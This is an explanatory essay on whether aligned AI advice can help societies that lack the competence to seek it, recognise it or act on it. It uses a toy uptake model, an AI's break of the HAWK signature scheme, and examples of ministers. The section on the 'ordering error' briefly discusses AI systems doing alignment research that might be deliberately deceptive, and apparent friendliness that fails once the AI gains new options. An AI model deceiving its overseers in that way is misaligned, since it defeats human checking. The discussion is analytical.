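# Does aligned AI presuppose the civilizational competence it is meant to supply?

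## What does the objection say, and what is it an objection to?

Many people expect very capable AI to help with the problems it brings by advising governments, designing safeguards and brokering deals between rivals. According to the circularity objection, a society benefits from such help only if it is already competent enough to seek good advice, tell it from bad advice and follow it. The societies able to use the help would then be the ones that need it less. Whether this is right affects how much work on institutions and public decision-making has to happen before advanced AI arrives, and how much can wait until AI can help.

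### Help with everything else

The objection targets a hope that starts from a narrow idea of what makes an AI safe. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or ability. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant doing their best for an employer. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect and still count as aligned. For example, they might buy apples because they wrongly believe the employer prefers them to oranges. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano used the fuller name "intent alignment" and said that such systems would do for people what people now do for each other, and would "help us solve problems".

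The definition sets no standard for what the operator wants, so even a careless operator can have a perfectly aligned AI. Christiano defined alignment this way on purpose, to separate it from other problems such as "solving philosophy".

On this view, AI can help with the wide problems once developers have solved the narrow one. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the aim as "safe, superintelligent help". A superintelligent AI is one that is vastly better than any human expert at almost every kind of thinking. Carlsmith most wants help with the transition to advanced AI, and the tasks involved are close to those a competent civilization carries out: making the next generation of systems safe (or finding out that nobody can yet), dealing with the dangers that incautious developers create, improving governance and coordination, and making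 wise decisions about what to do next, including on hard ethical questions.

For Carlsmith, the goal of solving alignment is access to AI's benefits. People have that access even if they could use the AI to cure cancer and don't, or if a totalitarian regime puts it mainly to bad uses. Whether they choose to use it well "is a different story", and the circularity objection is about that choice.

Others expect more of aligned AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, close-minded and incompetent. It suggests that aligned AI could "better navigate many complex challenges", and that refusing to hand over control might therefore be a grave mistake.

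*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a period in which AI takes over research and produces a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It sets out, in order to answer, an imagined sceptic's argument that only work on alignment is worth doing now. If superintelligence turns out catastrophically misaligned, the sceptic argues, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it turns out aligned, people will use it to solve their other problems, so work on those problems can wait.

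MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, expanding the manual search for drug candidates today makes a difference only until the AI arrives. Much of their disagreement elsewhere is about timing, not circularity, because the help would come too late. A small group might use mid-level AI to seize a country before any superintelligence exists to help prevent it, and treaties take years to negotiate.

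Another part of their reply concerns whether decision-makers will use AI's help once it is available, rather than when it will arrive. They may be slow to use it because they don't know or trust the technology. They may also expect to dislike the advice even when it is correct, and follow only what they find intuitively appealing. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, yet they choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity. A society might likewise learn to "automate wisdom" and then ignore the results.

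### What competence consists of

Civilizational competence is how well a society as a whole notices, understands and responds to the problems it faces. Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, gives the idea a more exact form for the case of alignment. Nature sets the technical difficulty: whether, for instance, common ways of training AI tend to produce systems that scheme against their makers. Carlsmith calls these settings the problem profile. A civilization's competence is then the range of problem profiles on which it would avoid losing control to AI. Since nobody knows which profile is the real one, the overall chance is a sum over all of them:

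P(control kept) = Σ P(profile) × P(control kept | profile)

Competence enters through the last term. People cannot make the problem easier than it is, but a more competent civilization gets through harder versions of it. Carlsmith breaks this competence into three "security factors" and one catch-all:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. A better method for controlling an AI's motives is an example.
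- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is, for instance by testing a new model for dangerous capabilities.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it, as when rival developers agree to pause and can verify that the others have paused too.
- Backdrop capacity is how well the society works in general. Courts and a government that people have good reason to trust belong here.

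The model is about loss of control, though Carlsmith notes that in principle it extends to other risks that grow with AI's capabilities.

Carlsmith also imagines an expedition in a dark cave, parts of which are coated in a slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. A brilliant assistant could build the party a better lamp and a better flashlight, but the party has to stand still by itself. If half of its members are racing the other half to the far end, a better flashlight may not slow anyone down.

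Carlsmith sees this difficulty. AI labour could make a worldwide pause on AI development more feasible by helping with negotiation, monitoring and enforcement. But if governments can already institute a pause and mainly lack the political will, Carlsmith writes, it is unclear how much AI labour would help on its own.

Backdrop capacity raises a similar doubt. Carlsmith includes under it the general availability of good advice, the quality of institutions, the ability to resolve conflicts, and virtues such as prudence and integrity. Cheap AI advisers (AI systems that inform or recommend decisions that people still make) would enormously increase the supply of good advice, but it is unclear how much that would help a society short of the other items.

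### The argument, premise by premise

One more term makes the argument easy to state. Uptake is the share of the good advice available to a society that its decision-makers ask for, recognise as good and act on. The argument then runs:

1. AI help raises a civilization's competence only through uptake.
2. Uptake takes three steps: people with the power to decide have to ask for the advice, recognise it as good and act on it.
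3. Each of these steps takes competence.
4. Competence is what the civilization was missing, and the reason it wanted help.

Therefore AI help cannot supply the missing competence.

The opening premise holds even when AI produces something other than advice, such as a vaccine, because people still have to approve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse recall that the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the phase 3 trial results were announced, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. An AI that discovered the vaccine sooner would not have shortened that delay.

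Losses at the three steps also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that leaders ask for advice on half of the questions where good advice exists, recognise it as good in half of those cases, and act on half of what they recognise. They then act on ½ × ½ × ½, or one eighth, of the good advice available. Perfecting any one step would raise that only to a quarter. A cleverer AI makes the advice they act on more valuable, but it doesn't increase the share they act on unless it also makes them more likely to ask for advice, recognise it as good or act on it.

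The reason to think each step takes competence is that the steps match the parts of competence almost one for one. Leaders ask about a problem once they have noticed it. To recognise a good answer, they need some understanding of the matter, or at least of whom to trust on it. Acting on the answer is responding, which requires authority, coordination and patience. A society that does these things badly will therefore still do them badly when it starts using AI.

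People who press the objection grant, for the sake of argument, that the AI is not scheming and gives the best advice it can. This sets their worry apart from the fear of rogue AI. It also differs from the worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy and the state. Because the objection already assumes alignment, better alignment research, in Christiano's sense, does not directly answer it. An AI can still do everything its operator wants when the operator never asks the important question, or asks it and dismisses the answer.

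### Where the parts come from

This argument appears to have no canonical statement. Different authors have made parts of it, usually while discussing something else, and one part is five centuries old. In a chapter on flatterers in *The Prince*, Niccolò Machiavelli states as an axiom that "a prince who is not wise himself will never take good advice". He argues that each counsellor thinks of his own interests, and an unwise prince can neither see through the counsellors nor reconcile their advice. The one exception he allows is a prince who by chance hands all his affairs to one very prudent man. That prince will enjoy good government for a short while, until the man takes the state from him.

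The parallel with AI is imperfect in a way that favours the hopeful side. An aligned AI has no interests of its own to pursue against its operator's, and by assumption it would not take the state. But the phrase "by chance" still applies. A prince without judgement has no dependable way of choosing the right counsellor or the right moment to defer, and an operator without judgement has the same problem, whether taking an AI's advice or handing it control.

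Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing writer on AI safety, focuses in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* on illegible problems. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, the introduction to an interview with Dai, describes these as crucially important issues that are on almost nobody's radar. Dai fears that company leaders, officials and voters will let the development of advanced AI go ahead without knowing that some of these problems exist. One source of hope is that future AI advisers might grasp the problems even if today's leaders do not. But many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy, and Dai considers the weakness of AI at philosophy to be itself a problem that few people see. People would therefore have to notice this neglected problem with AI advisers before they could get advisers able to notice the others.

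One commenter on Dai's post is even more pessimistic, and says AI companies would refuse a finished solution to these philosophical problems because accepting it would be unprofitable. Another replies that company heads would gladly accept a solution that kept them from losing control of AI. Refusing good advice for profit is a failure of incentives more than of understanding, but either failure makes good advice less likely to be used.

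*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026), an essay by a self-described newcomer to the field, argues that existing models of gradual disempowerment assume "sufficient societal cognition and functioning institutions" at the start and treat their decline as a later effect of dependence on AI. The essay questions whether that competence exists at the start. Its evidence is largely American and includes a rise in the share of US adults at the lowest levels of literacy, from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Such figures are a reason for concern about the public's ability to follow a complicated argument, but they are weak evidence about how ministers or company boards treat expert advice, and uptake depends mostly on them.

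### A minister and a launch date

Take an energy minister whose national grid operator plans to let a new AI system balance the grid starting next month. The ministry has an intent-aligned AI adviser. If it had the test records, the adviser would point out that nobody has tried the system in a severe cold snap and recommend a six-month delay.

The minister has to see that there is a question before asking it, but the launch has been in the calendar for a year and the briefing papers describe it as settled. Security rules may also prevent the adviser from seeing the test records. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful models then available to the public.

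Suppose the minister asks anyway and gets the warning. The grid operator also has an aligned adviser, and asked it for the best case for launching on time. The minister has that report too, and it describes the risk as small. The minister trained as a lawyer and cannot check the engineering in either document, so must rely on cruder signs, such as which adviser was right last time or which answer would cause less trouble.

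Suppose the minister picks the right report. A delay is capability restraint on a small scale, and the minister cannot impose it alone. The operator has signed contracts, the finance ministry has counted the savings in this year's budget, and the law allows only a thirty-day suspension. The adviser can draft an emergency order and a persuasive letter to the finance minister. If the cabinet will not back the order, the system takes over the grid after thirty days, even though the adviser was right and the minister believed it.

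## Is it a true circle, a threshold or only a limit?

The energy minister failed to delay the launch, but a slightly better-equipped ministry might have managed it. A law allowing a six-month suspension would have been enough. So in this example, a society loses a benefit because it lacks a little competence. The objection's conclusion is much stronger, that AI help cannot supply the missing competence at all. Whether that follows depends on how much competence it takes to ask for advice, to recognise it and to act on it, and the premises leave this open.

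Learning to read is a useful comparison. Someone who cannot read at all gets nothing from a printed manual on reading, however good it is, because using the manual takes the skill it teaches. Someone who reads haltingly can work through a simple book, come out a better reader and move on to a harder one. Between two people who both read well, the better reader just gets through the library faster. The circularity objection has three readings along the same lines:

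- A vicious circle: a society needs all of the competence it is missing before it can use the help. Any society able to use the help has no need of it.
- A threshold: a society needs some minimum. Above it, bootstrapping works, meaning that a small amount of competence brings in more, which makes the next gain possible. Below it, bootstrapping fails.
- A limit on speed: uptake merely grows with competence. Every society gains something from AI help, and the less competent ones gain more slowly.

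Only the vicious circle supports the conclusion as it stands. Which of the three applies affects what people should do before advanced AI arrives. If the circle is vicious, people have to build all of the missing competence themselves. If there is a threshold, early work on institutions helps most in a society just below it, and may help little in one far below or well above it. If competence only limits the speed, early work gives people more time, which they may be able to get with less effort in other ways.

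Carlsmith's account of competence fits the third reading. The aim is to raise competence at the margin wherever the expected benefit is highest, rather than to guarantee safety however hard the problem turns out to be. A society that can handle a few more of the harder versions of the AI problem has gained something, even if it would still fail on the hardest.

### Solving a problem and using a solution

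The vicious-circle reading is appealing largely because it uses "competence" in two senses. The competence a civilization lacks when it wants help is the ability to find solutions to certain problems. In the premise about uptake, competence means the ability to use a solution that someone else has found. Most people who take antibiotics correctly could never have discovered one. If using a solution takes far less skill than finding it, a society can be able to use solutions it could not have found, and aligned AI doesn't presuppose the competence it is meant to supply.

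Cryptography supplied a good example in 2026. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. It was a candidate to become a standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced HAWK and eight rivals to the next round (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

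The HAWK scheme had a flaw that two years of expert review had missed. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified an attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest key size, the expected computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

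The researcher working with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the branch of mathematics behind HAWK. Human input was mostly project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas. The attack was also easy to check, because it runs from start to finish on a computer. A sceptic can run it against a small key and see whether it recovers the secret, without following the mathematics.

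HAWK's designers then acted on the finding. The scheme was a candidate until July 29, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), which is the day after Anthropic published. (They had known of the attack since June, so this is no measure of how quickly they checked it.)

The gap between finding and using was narrower here than those figures suggest, because experts were close to solving the problem unaided. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, recalls three or four earlier attacks by other researchers that "came very close". Daan van Gent, who had made progress towards an attack with a colleague, thinks only one small step was missing, and a human reached similar results later that week.

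They also had an institution ready to receive the answer. NIST publishes candidate schemes so that outsiders can attack them, and the designers know that a serious flaw may eliminate their scheme. Years of work by competent people were part of the reason the help was easy to use.

Checking can take far more work than this. The same model made the best known attack of its type on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack requires an impossible amount of data, so people had to verify the reasoning instead of running it. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it.

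The objection should be tested by comparing the effort of checking the attack with the effort of finding it without AI, and specialists had failed to find it in a long line of papers. People took longer to check the answer than the AI took to produce it, which looks bad for the hopeful side, but the AI's speed is the wrong comparison. Two outsiders could still benefit from help that they could not have supplied themselves. The researcher running the search contributed mainly persistence. The model at first judged the task hopeless and later proposed switching to a different cipher, and the researcher kept sending it back to work.

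The AI's speed also matters because uptake is a share of what the AI produces. If AI systems produce a hundred such results and people can check only ten, uptake falls to at most a tenth, even though nobody has become less competent. Anthropic expects something like this in cryptography, with human researchers becoming the bottleneck as they study and validate the models' results.

For some problems, though, using the help is the same as solving the problem. In Carlsmith's cave party example, following advice to stand still means exercising the restraint that the party's members lacked.

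A commenter on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* does not address this difficulty. The commenter imagines trustworthy AI advisers who see that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself) is likely and warn against it, after which "humanity could coordinate around that advice". Perhaps it could, since some of the failure to coordinate may come from honest disagreement about the danger. A trusted warning would help with that disagreement, but not with a lack of restraint.

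The charge of ambiguity is therefore a strong reply to the objection when a society lacks a discovery, such as a new drug or a flaw in a cipher, but a very weak one when it lacks restraint. Many problems combine the two. The minister's adviser, for example, could supply the missing engineering judgement but not the cabinet's consent.

### Competence over several rounds

The three readings differ only in how uptake depends on competence, and a small model can show how much that difference matters. The model was made for this report as an illustration, and its numbers don't come from data.

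Let c be the share of important decisions that a society handles well. Of the decisions it handles badly, advice would fix a share q if the society took it up, and it takes up a share u(c). Meanwhile problems get harder, and in each round the society loses a share d of the competence it has. Then

next c = c + q·u(c)·(1 − c) − d·c

If q = 0.5 and d = 0.08, good advice could fix half of the badly handled decisions, and harder problems reduce existing competence by 8% per round. A round might be a few years or an electoral term.

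The first case is a limit on speed, where uptake equals competence (u = c). A society with competence 0.3 then takes up 30% of the good advice it gets. In one round it gains 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105 and loses 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.024, a net gain of 0.081. Competence grows until gain and loss balance, at 0.5 × (1 − c) = 0.08, or c = 0.84. It climbs towards that level from any positive starting point below it, even 0.01.

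Now suppose that uptake requires two steps, say recognising the advice and acting on it, and that each succeeds with probability c, independently of the other. Then u = c². From 0.3, the society gains 0.5 × 0.09 × 0.7 = 0.0315 and loses the same 0.024, for a net gain of 0.0075. Gain and loss balance when c × (1 − c) = 0.16, which gives c = 0.2 or 0.8. A society that starts above 0.2 moves towards 0.8, and one that starts below 0.2 decays towards zero. Losses exceed gains at low competence because halving competence halves the losses but cuts uptake to a quarter.

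For the vicious circle, let u be zero whenever c is below 0.8. The society then takes up no advice, and c falls by 8% a round whether it starts at 0.1 or 0.79.

| Uptake rule | Change in one round from c = 0.3 | Where the society ends up |
|---|---|---|
| u = c (limit on speed) | +0.081 | Near 0.84 from any positive start |
| u = c² (threshold) | +0.0075 | Near 0.8 from above 0.2; near zero from below 0.2 |
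| u = 0 below 0.8 (vicious circle) | −0.024 | Near zero from any start below 0.8 |

On this view, a vicious circle is a very high threshold. Only societies above 0.8 can use the help, and they already handle more than four fifths of their decisions well. At the opposite extreme is the hopeful commenter's scenario, in which humanity simply coordinates around good advice. In that case u is 1 at every level of competence, and a society at 0.3 gains 0.326 in a single round.

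A threshold differs from a limit by more than the table suggests, even for a society safely above the threshold. A society starting at 0.3 needs three rounds to handle more than half of its decisions well under u = c, but fifteen under u = c². If the decisive choices about AI come soon, a society above the threshold may fare nearly as badly as one below it.

The position of the threshold, and whether there is one, also depends on the other numbers:

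- If problems get harder faster, the threshold rises, and once d exceeds 0.125 every start decays under u = c². The product c × (1 − c) is never more than 0.25, so gains can never keep up. A great deal therefore depends on how large d really is.
- Better advice lowers the threshold. With q = 1, advice could fix every badly handled decision, and the threshold drops from 0.2 to about 0.09. In the vicious case a perfect adviser changes nothing below 0.8.
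- A further step that can fail makes things much worse. If asking, recognising and acting each succeed with probability c, then u = c³, and with the original q and d every start decays. Lowering d to 0.07 restores a threshold, but at about 0.57.
- A little uptake that does not depend on competence removes the threshold. Add 0.02 to u = c² at every level, for the advice that a society follows through luck, habit or legal duty, and even a start at zero climbs to about 0.81.

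The last of these probably matters most for judging the objection. In the model, a threshold near the bottom requires uptake to fall almost to nothing as competence does. Believing in such a threshold therefore means believing that a badly run society follows practically no good advice, which is a stronger claim than that it follows little. The steps may also not be independent. If the officials who recognise good advice tend to be the ones with the power to act on it, uptake falls more slowly than the square or the cube of competence.

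### One number for a whole civilization

The model's largest simplification is using a single c for everyone. Suppose one government is at 0.4 and another at 0.1, with u = c² for both. The first climbs and the second decays. A model that used their average, 0.25, would show a single society climbing, which describes neither government.

Which of the two governments matters more depends on the problem. One competent group can find a flaw in a cipher for everyone, but with dangerous technology the least careful actor may decide the outcome. In Carlsmith's account of AI development, one developer may be cautious and good at judging risk while another is neither, and each may take greater risks for fear that a rival will gain power or market share.

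Influence can also run the other way. Developers can share safety research and good practices or join common governance schemes, and in the model, a strong actor might help a weak one cross the threshold.

People also vary in their willingness to use AI help. According to *Full Stack Alignment*, a talk on building "Wise AIs", some people would love to use such systems and lots of others wouldn't want to. Demand for unwise AI would continue, so AI companies would keep making it and race towards superintelligence rather than "super-wisdom". If that is right, we can infer little about how the race will go from high uptake among willing users.

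Competence also differs from one problem to the next, even within a single government. A country can run an excellent central bank and a dreadful planning system. Carlsmith uses a single scale for convenience, but treats both problems and competence as having many dimensions and warns that a strategy that works on one version of the AI problem may do much less on another. So there is no reason to expect one threshold for a whole civilization. A society might be well above the threshold for cryptography and far below the one for arms control, and bootstrapping could begin in the areas already above their thresholds. The history of institutions built step by step is better evidence than the equation on whether gains in those areas would spread to the others, which the equation cannot settle.

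Some of the model's smaller omissions also bias its results. In the model, all decisions count equally and a society can make up for any mistake later, but real mistakes with advanced AI may be permanent. A society that needs fifteen rounds to become half competent gets no benefit from its good long-run prospects if it faces an irreversible decision in the fourth. The model is also too hopeful because it assumes that bad advice does no harm.

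On the other hand, the equation assumes that uptake depends only on c, which the HAWK case casts doubt on. Where people can easily check an answer, uptake can be high even when they could have solved few of the problems themselves, and the equation then underestimates uptake.

### The "ordering error" in alignment research

Another charge of circularity is easy to confuse with this one. Many AI developers hope to use AI systems to work out how to align later, more capable ones. In 2024 Connor Leahy and co-authors argued that this plan has an "ordering error", because people need aligned AI before they can safely use AI for this work.

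Leahy and co-authors ask the reader to imagine AI systems that do the equivalent of decades of human research on alignment. Somebody then has to find out whether the results are correct, mistaken or deliberately deceptive. They compare the human checkers to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. They grant that checking may be faster than doing the research, but expect each breakthrough to take years to verify. They object that the optimistic story assumes alignment at some point without explaining how it came about.

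*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* contains a similar criticism of superalignment, a former OpenAI programme that aimed to have AIs do this research. Developers can train an AI to seem friendly in situations like those it was trained on, but according to the critique, the friendliness might not last once the AI had invented new technology and given itself new options.

A complete solution to alignment would eliminate the ordering error, which concerns AI that nobody has yet aligned. The circularity objection would remain, because it already assumes that AI is aligned. Conversely, even a very well governed civilization would have to worry about whether the AIs doing its research were deceiving it.

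The two arguments have the same logical structure, and in both it matters how much is needed. If people must solve alignment completely before AI can contribute anything, the ordering error is a vicious circle. But if an AI too weak to do serious harm can produce useful work that people can check, there is only a threshold, and the process can start with modest systems. Carlsmith's possible intermediate goals include this kind of safe access to AI labour well short of superintelligence, for instance from automated alignment researchers.

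Others think this route is closed. As Carlsmith understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, want the world to pause AI development and then enhance human abilities, so that smarter humans can solve alignment. Their plan avoids the ordering error because no untrusted AI does the crucial work. But a worldwide pause long enough to enhance humans would take more restraint and coordination than almost any other proposal, and according to the circularity objection, the world is short of these kinds of competence.

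## Would people in power ask for the advice?

Asking for advice looks easier than recognising good advice or acting on it. Typing a question takes almost no skill, and a leader with a brilliant, honest AI adviser has an obvious reason to use it. Leaders who don't ask will therefore mostly lack a motive. They may not want the answer, or may not realise they need one.

### Who is the "we" that asks?

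Whether people would ask for the advice was one issue in a 2025 online debate about gradual disempowerment. One participant argued that the danger largely goes away once every AI reliably serves the person it works for. The participant expected people to ask their AIs where a proposed way of running a company or a country would lead, and to choose something else if the AIs predicted that humans would end up powerless. The participant was very sceptical of a future in which developers have solved alignment but nobody asks.

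The argument assumes only that people in power are selfish, not that they are wise or public-spirited. Shareholders, directors and ministers want to keep their power, so they would ask for advice about any change that might threaten it. They wouldn't have to coordinate, since each could look after their own position. The participant accepted that problems requiring coordination might persist, and that some people might grab power by cutting others off from honest AI advice. But the participant did not believe that very powerful people would ask for no advice at all before the organisations they run had deluded them.

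Ordinary politics and business offer some evidence that people in power would ask for advice. Governments commission private polls, and boards hire advisers when they fear a hostile takeover. Even Machiavelli's unwise prince presumably wanted to stay in power, which would give him a reason to seek advice.

An opponent asked who this "we" was. In the opponent's view, chief executives and prime ministers direct their institutions much less than the argument assumes. They sometimes pursue their own interests, but they also keep the institution growing, respond to pressure from all sides and try to avoid flagrant harm to citizens or shareholders. They get power, status and money from the institution and serve it in return, mostly without noticing the bargain and sincerely believing they are doing right.

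A leader like this may consult an AI all day, but mostly about the institution's business, such as how to win a vote or cut costs by a tenth. Nobody has the job of asking whether the institution is slowly making people unnecessary.

Another participant brought up the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2020, US rules kept many laboratories from using coronavirus tests they had developed themselves. An official who thought to ask an AI whether to restrict testing during an epidemic would hardly have needed it to see that the idea was absurd. Junior officials would more likely have asked what the standard procedure was, and senior officials which decision was least likely to backfire on them. An aligned AI could have answered both questions truthfully, and the rules might still not have changed.

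So the disagreement is more about what leaders would ask than whether they would ask. Self-interest gives them a good reason to ask about sudden, personal threats, but little reason to ask about slow ones. A minister who expects to serve for three years has a selfish reason to ask about those years. But if a policy gradually reduces voters' influence over thirty years, ten ministers in a row can each fail to ask about it without suffering for it.

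### Whom the advice would help

In the discussion of Wei Dai's list of neglected problems, the commenter who expected AI companies to refuse a solution, even "on a plate", argued that they have a commercial motive to do so. An AI that was really aligned with the public would, in the commenter's view, decline to put large numbers of people out of work or fill the internet with junk, and companies cannot sell such an AI. (This is a broader sense of "aligned" than Christiano's, which concerns only what the operator wants.) Many leaders, investors and early employees of the AI labs started out very worried about safety, and the labs are racing anyway. If the market could push people who already understood the danger into racing, the commenter saw little point in explaining it to others.

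The reply to this commenter also appeals to the motives of company heads. If they lost control of AI, they would die or lose their power along with everyone else, so even those who might like AI to make them rulers of the world would accept a working solution.

Both sides could be right, because they have different advice in mind. A solution to loss of control protects the person who receives it, whereas a warning about mass unemployment mainly protects other people, and the person who acts on it has to make the sacrifices.

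A rough formula shows why this matters for asking. Let B be the total benefit of acting on the advice, s the share of that benefit the leader receives or cares about, and K the cost to the leader of acting. Let p be the chance that the adviser will recommend a change, and a the cost of asking, in time, embarrassment or a written record. A leader then has a reason to ask when

p × (s·B − K) > a

Suppose B is 1,000, s is 1% and p is 20%. If the leader would lose 5 by acting, the answer is worth 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 1, and the leader will ask as long as they would lose less than 1 by asking. If the leader would lose 20 by acting, 10 − 20 is negative. The leader would ignore the recommendation and so has no reason to seek it, even if they would lose nothing by asking. Quicker and cheaper AI advice would not change this. An AI could help by finding a remedy that does more good or leaves the leader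 with a smaller loss, but the leader has to ask before learning that such a remedy exists.

The energy minister may well be in this position. A blackout in a cold snap would be a disaster for the country, but somebody else may be running the ministry by then, while the row with the grid operator would start this week.

Real leaders are not wholly selfish, and caring about other people raises s. Dai is unsure how much of the trouble is really conflict. If everyone would ultimately arrive at the same values, today's conflicts are mistakes, and good advice could in principle correct them. Dai thinks it quite possible that only some conflicts are mistakes.

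If powerful people ask AI for advice mainly to serve their own interests, they may come through the transition well while others don't. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most convincing versions of the disempowerment worry either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans. Frequent use of AI advice does not protect against such a concentration and might speed it up. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that an AI adviser could readily tell a politician how to advance their narrow self-interest. Ordinary people could consult their own AIs, but Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, expects states and corporations to have AIs too, often more powerful ones.

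### Rules, habits and loyalty

Other leaders would gladly ask but can't, or they put it off. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that procurement rules and data privacy concerns could prevent political decision-makers from using advanced AI at key moments. Even where the rules allow it, unfamiliarity and distrust may hold people back.

Removing these obstacles doesn't take great wisdom. Governments can revise or waive their rules, sign confidentiality agreements with the main AI providers and start training staff before the advice becomes vital. Developers can build systems that are demonstrably secure enough for sensitive work. These obstacles limit how quickly a society benefits from AI, but they don't make those benefits depend on the competence AI is meant to supply. Still, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that getting useful AI help even a few months earlier could be enormously valuable in an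 intelligence explosion.

Leaders' preference for loyal advisers will be harder to change. When Hugo Chávez imposed price controls in Venezuela in 2003, almost any economist could have warned him of shortages, and a president can easily consult one. Chávez may not have asked, may not have listened, or may have had aims other than the country's prosperity. An AI economist would have made the warning easier to get, but lack of access to advice was not the obstacle.

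However, AI may weaken one reason leaders prefer loyalty to expertise. A brilliant human adviser might leak, plot or leave for a rival, so a nervous leader settles for someone loyal but less capable. An intent-aligned AI could be both loyal and expert. A leader might also admit gaps in their knowledge to it that they would hide from colleagues.

But the leader has to believe the AI is loyal, which may be hard if its maker is a foreign company with its own interests. Leaders also look for ideological conformity, as MacAskill and Moorhouse mention, and a leader who expects an AI to contradict a cherished belief can avoid the subject. For example, a president who has staked a career on price controls may ask only how to enforce them.

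### What officials ask now

Many people already use AI in their jobs. But a count of users includes both people who tidy up an email every few months and people who consult AI before every decision, so it is weak evidence of how often people seek its advice on important matters.

Some people in power use AI too. In 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often asked ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. His office said he gave them no sensitive information, so he presumably did not ask them about some of the most consequential questions a prime minister faces.

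The same year, a freedom of information request revealed the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The first question was about a real policy problem, but Kyle was asking for background rather than whether the government's own policy was a mistake.

The release of such records may discourage bolder questions. A minister who asks an AI whether a flagship scheme will fail creates a document that journalists may read later. If the AI predicts failure and the scheme goes ahead, the minister is worse off for having asked. The risk of asking is therefore highest for the questions where an honest answer would be most useful.

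The two cases show that powerful people sometimes ask AI for advice. But they are anecdotes, and it isn't clear in either case that the advice influenced a major decision before the government had made it.

Politicians' public remarks give some idea of which questions they have noticed. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, according to the head of a think tank that campaigns on these risks. Others may have asked about them in private. The campaigner also found that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos got ministers' staff interested in cyberattacks, but that their interest went no further. The campaigner is not a neutral source, but it is plausible that people ask about whichever danger is in the news.

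There are better records of whom officials meet. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Companies probably requested many of the meetings, so the count partly reflects who asked to meet officials. But the officials could easily have invited more academics. Their failure to do so supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's suspicion that good advice can be available for years without decision-makers seeking it.

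### Asking without knowing what to ask

Leaders can ask about a problem they haven't noticed. Dai suggests persuading decision-makers that there are probably important safety problems they cannot see, and that it is very risky to make momentous decisions based only on the visible ones. A leader who accepts this can ask an AI what they are missing, though doing so takes some humility. The energy minister, who never thought of cold weather, could still ask what might go wrong with the launch. This weakens the circularity objection's claim that leaders must notice a problem before they can get help with it.

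A rule requiring leaders to ask for advice might work better than persuasion when they would rather not know. Many countries require developers to study the environmental effects of a large project before building it, even if the developers don't care about the answer. A similar law could require ministries to consult an AI adviser about every major launch and publish the reply. For advances in AI, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing beforehand on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AIs have automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Without one, officials might see a series of modest advances and never realise that something serious was happening. The same trigger could also require officials to put a set of questions to an AI adviser.

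A legal duty to ask for advice would ensure that some requests are made regardless of a leader's competence, though officials could still leave the answers unread. A legislature would have to pass the law only once, and may find that easiest before anyone knows whose project will be criticized. Even an incurious minister would then receive the warning about cold weather, along with the grid operator's report describing the risk as small.

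## Can people without good judgement recognise good advice?

Even with a legal duty to consult an AI, the energy minister, a lawyer by training, would have to choose between the two reports. Philosophers call this the novice-expert problem: how can someone without expertise tell which expert to trust?

The problem is at least as old as Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave it its standard modern form. Goldman's novice has no time to become an expert before deciding, but can still look at five kinds of evidence:

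- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

### The evidence applied to an AI adviser

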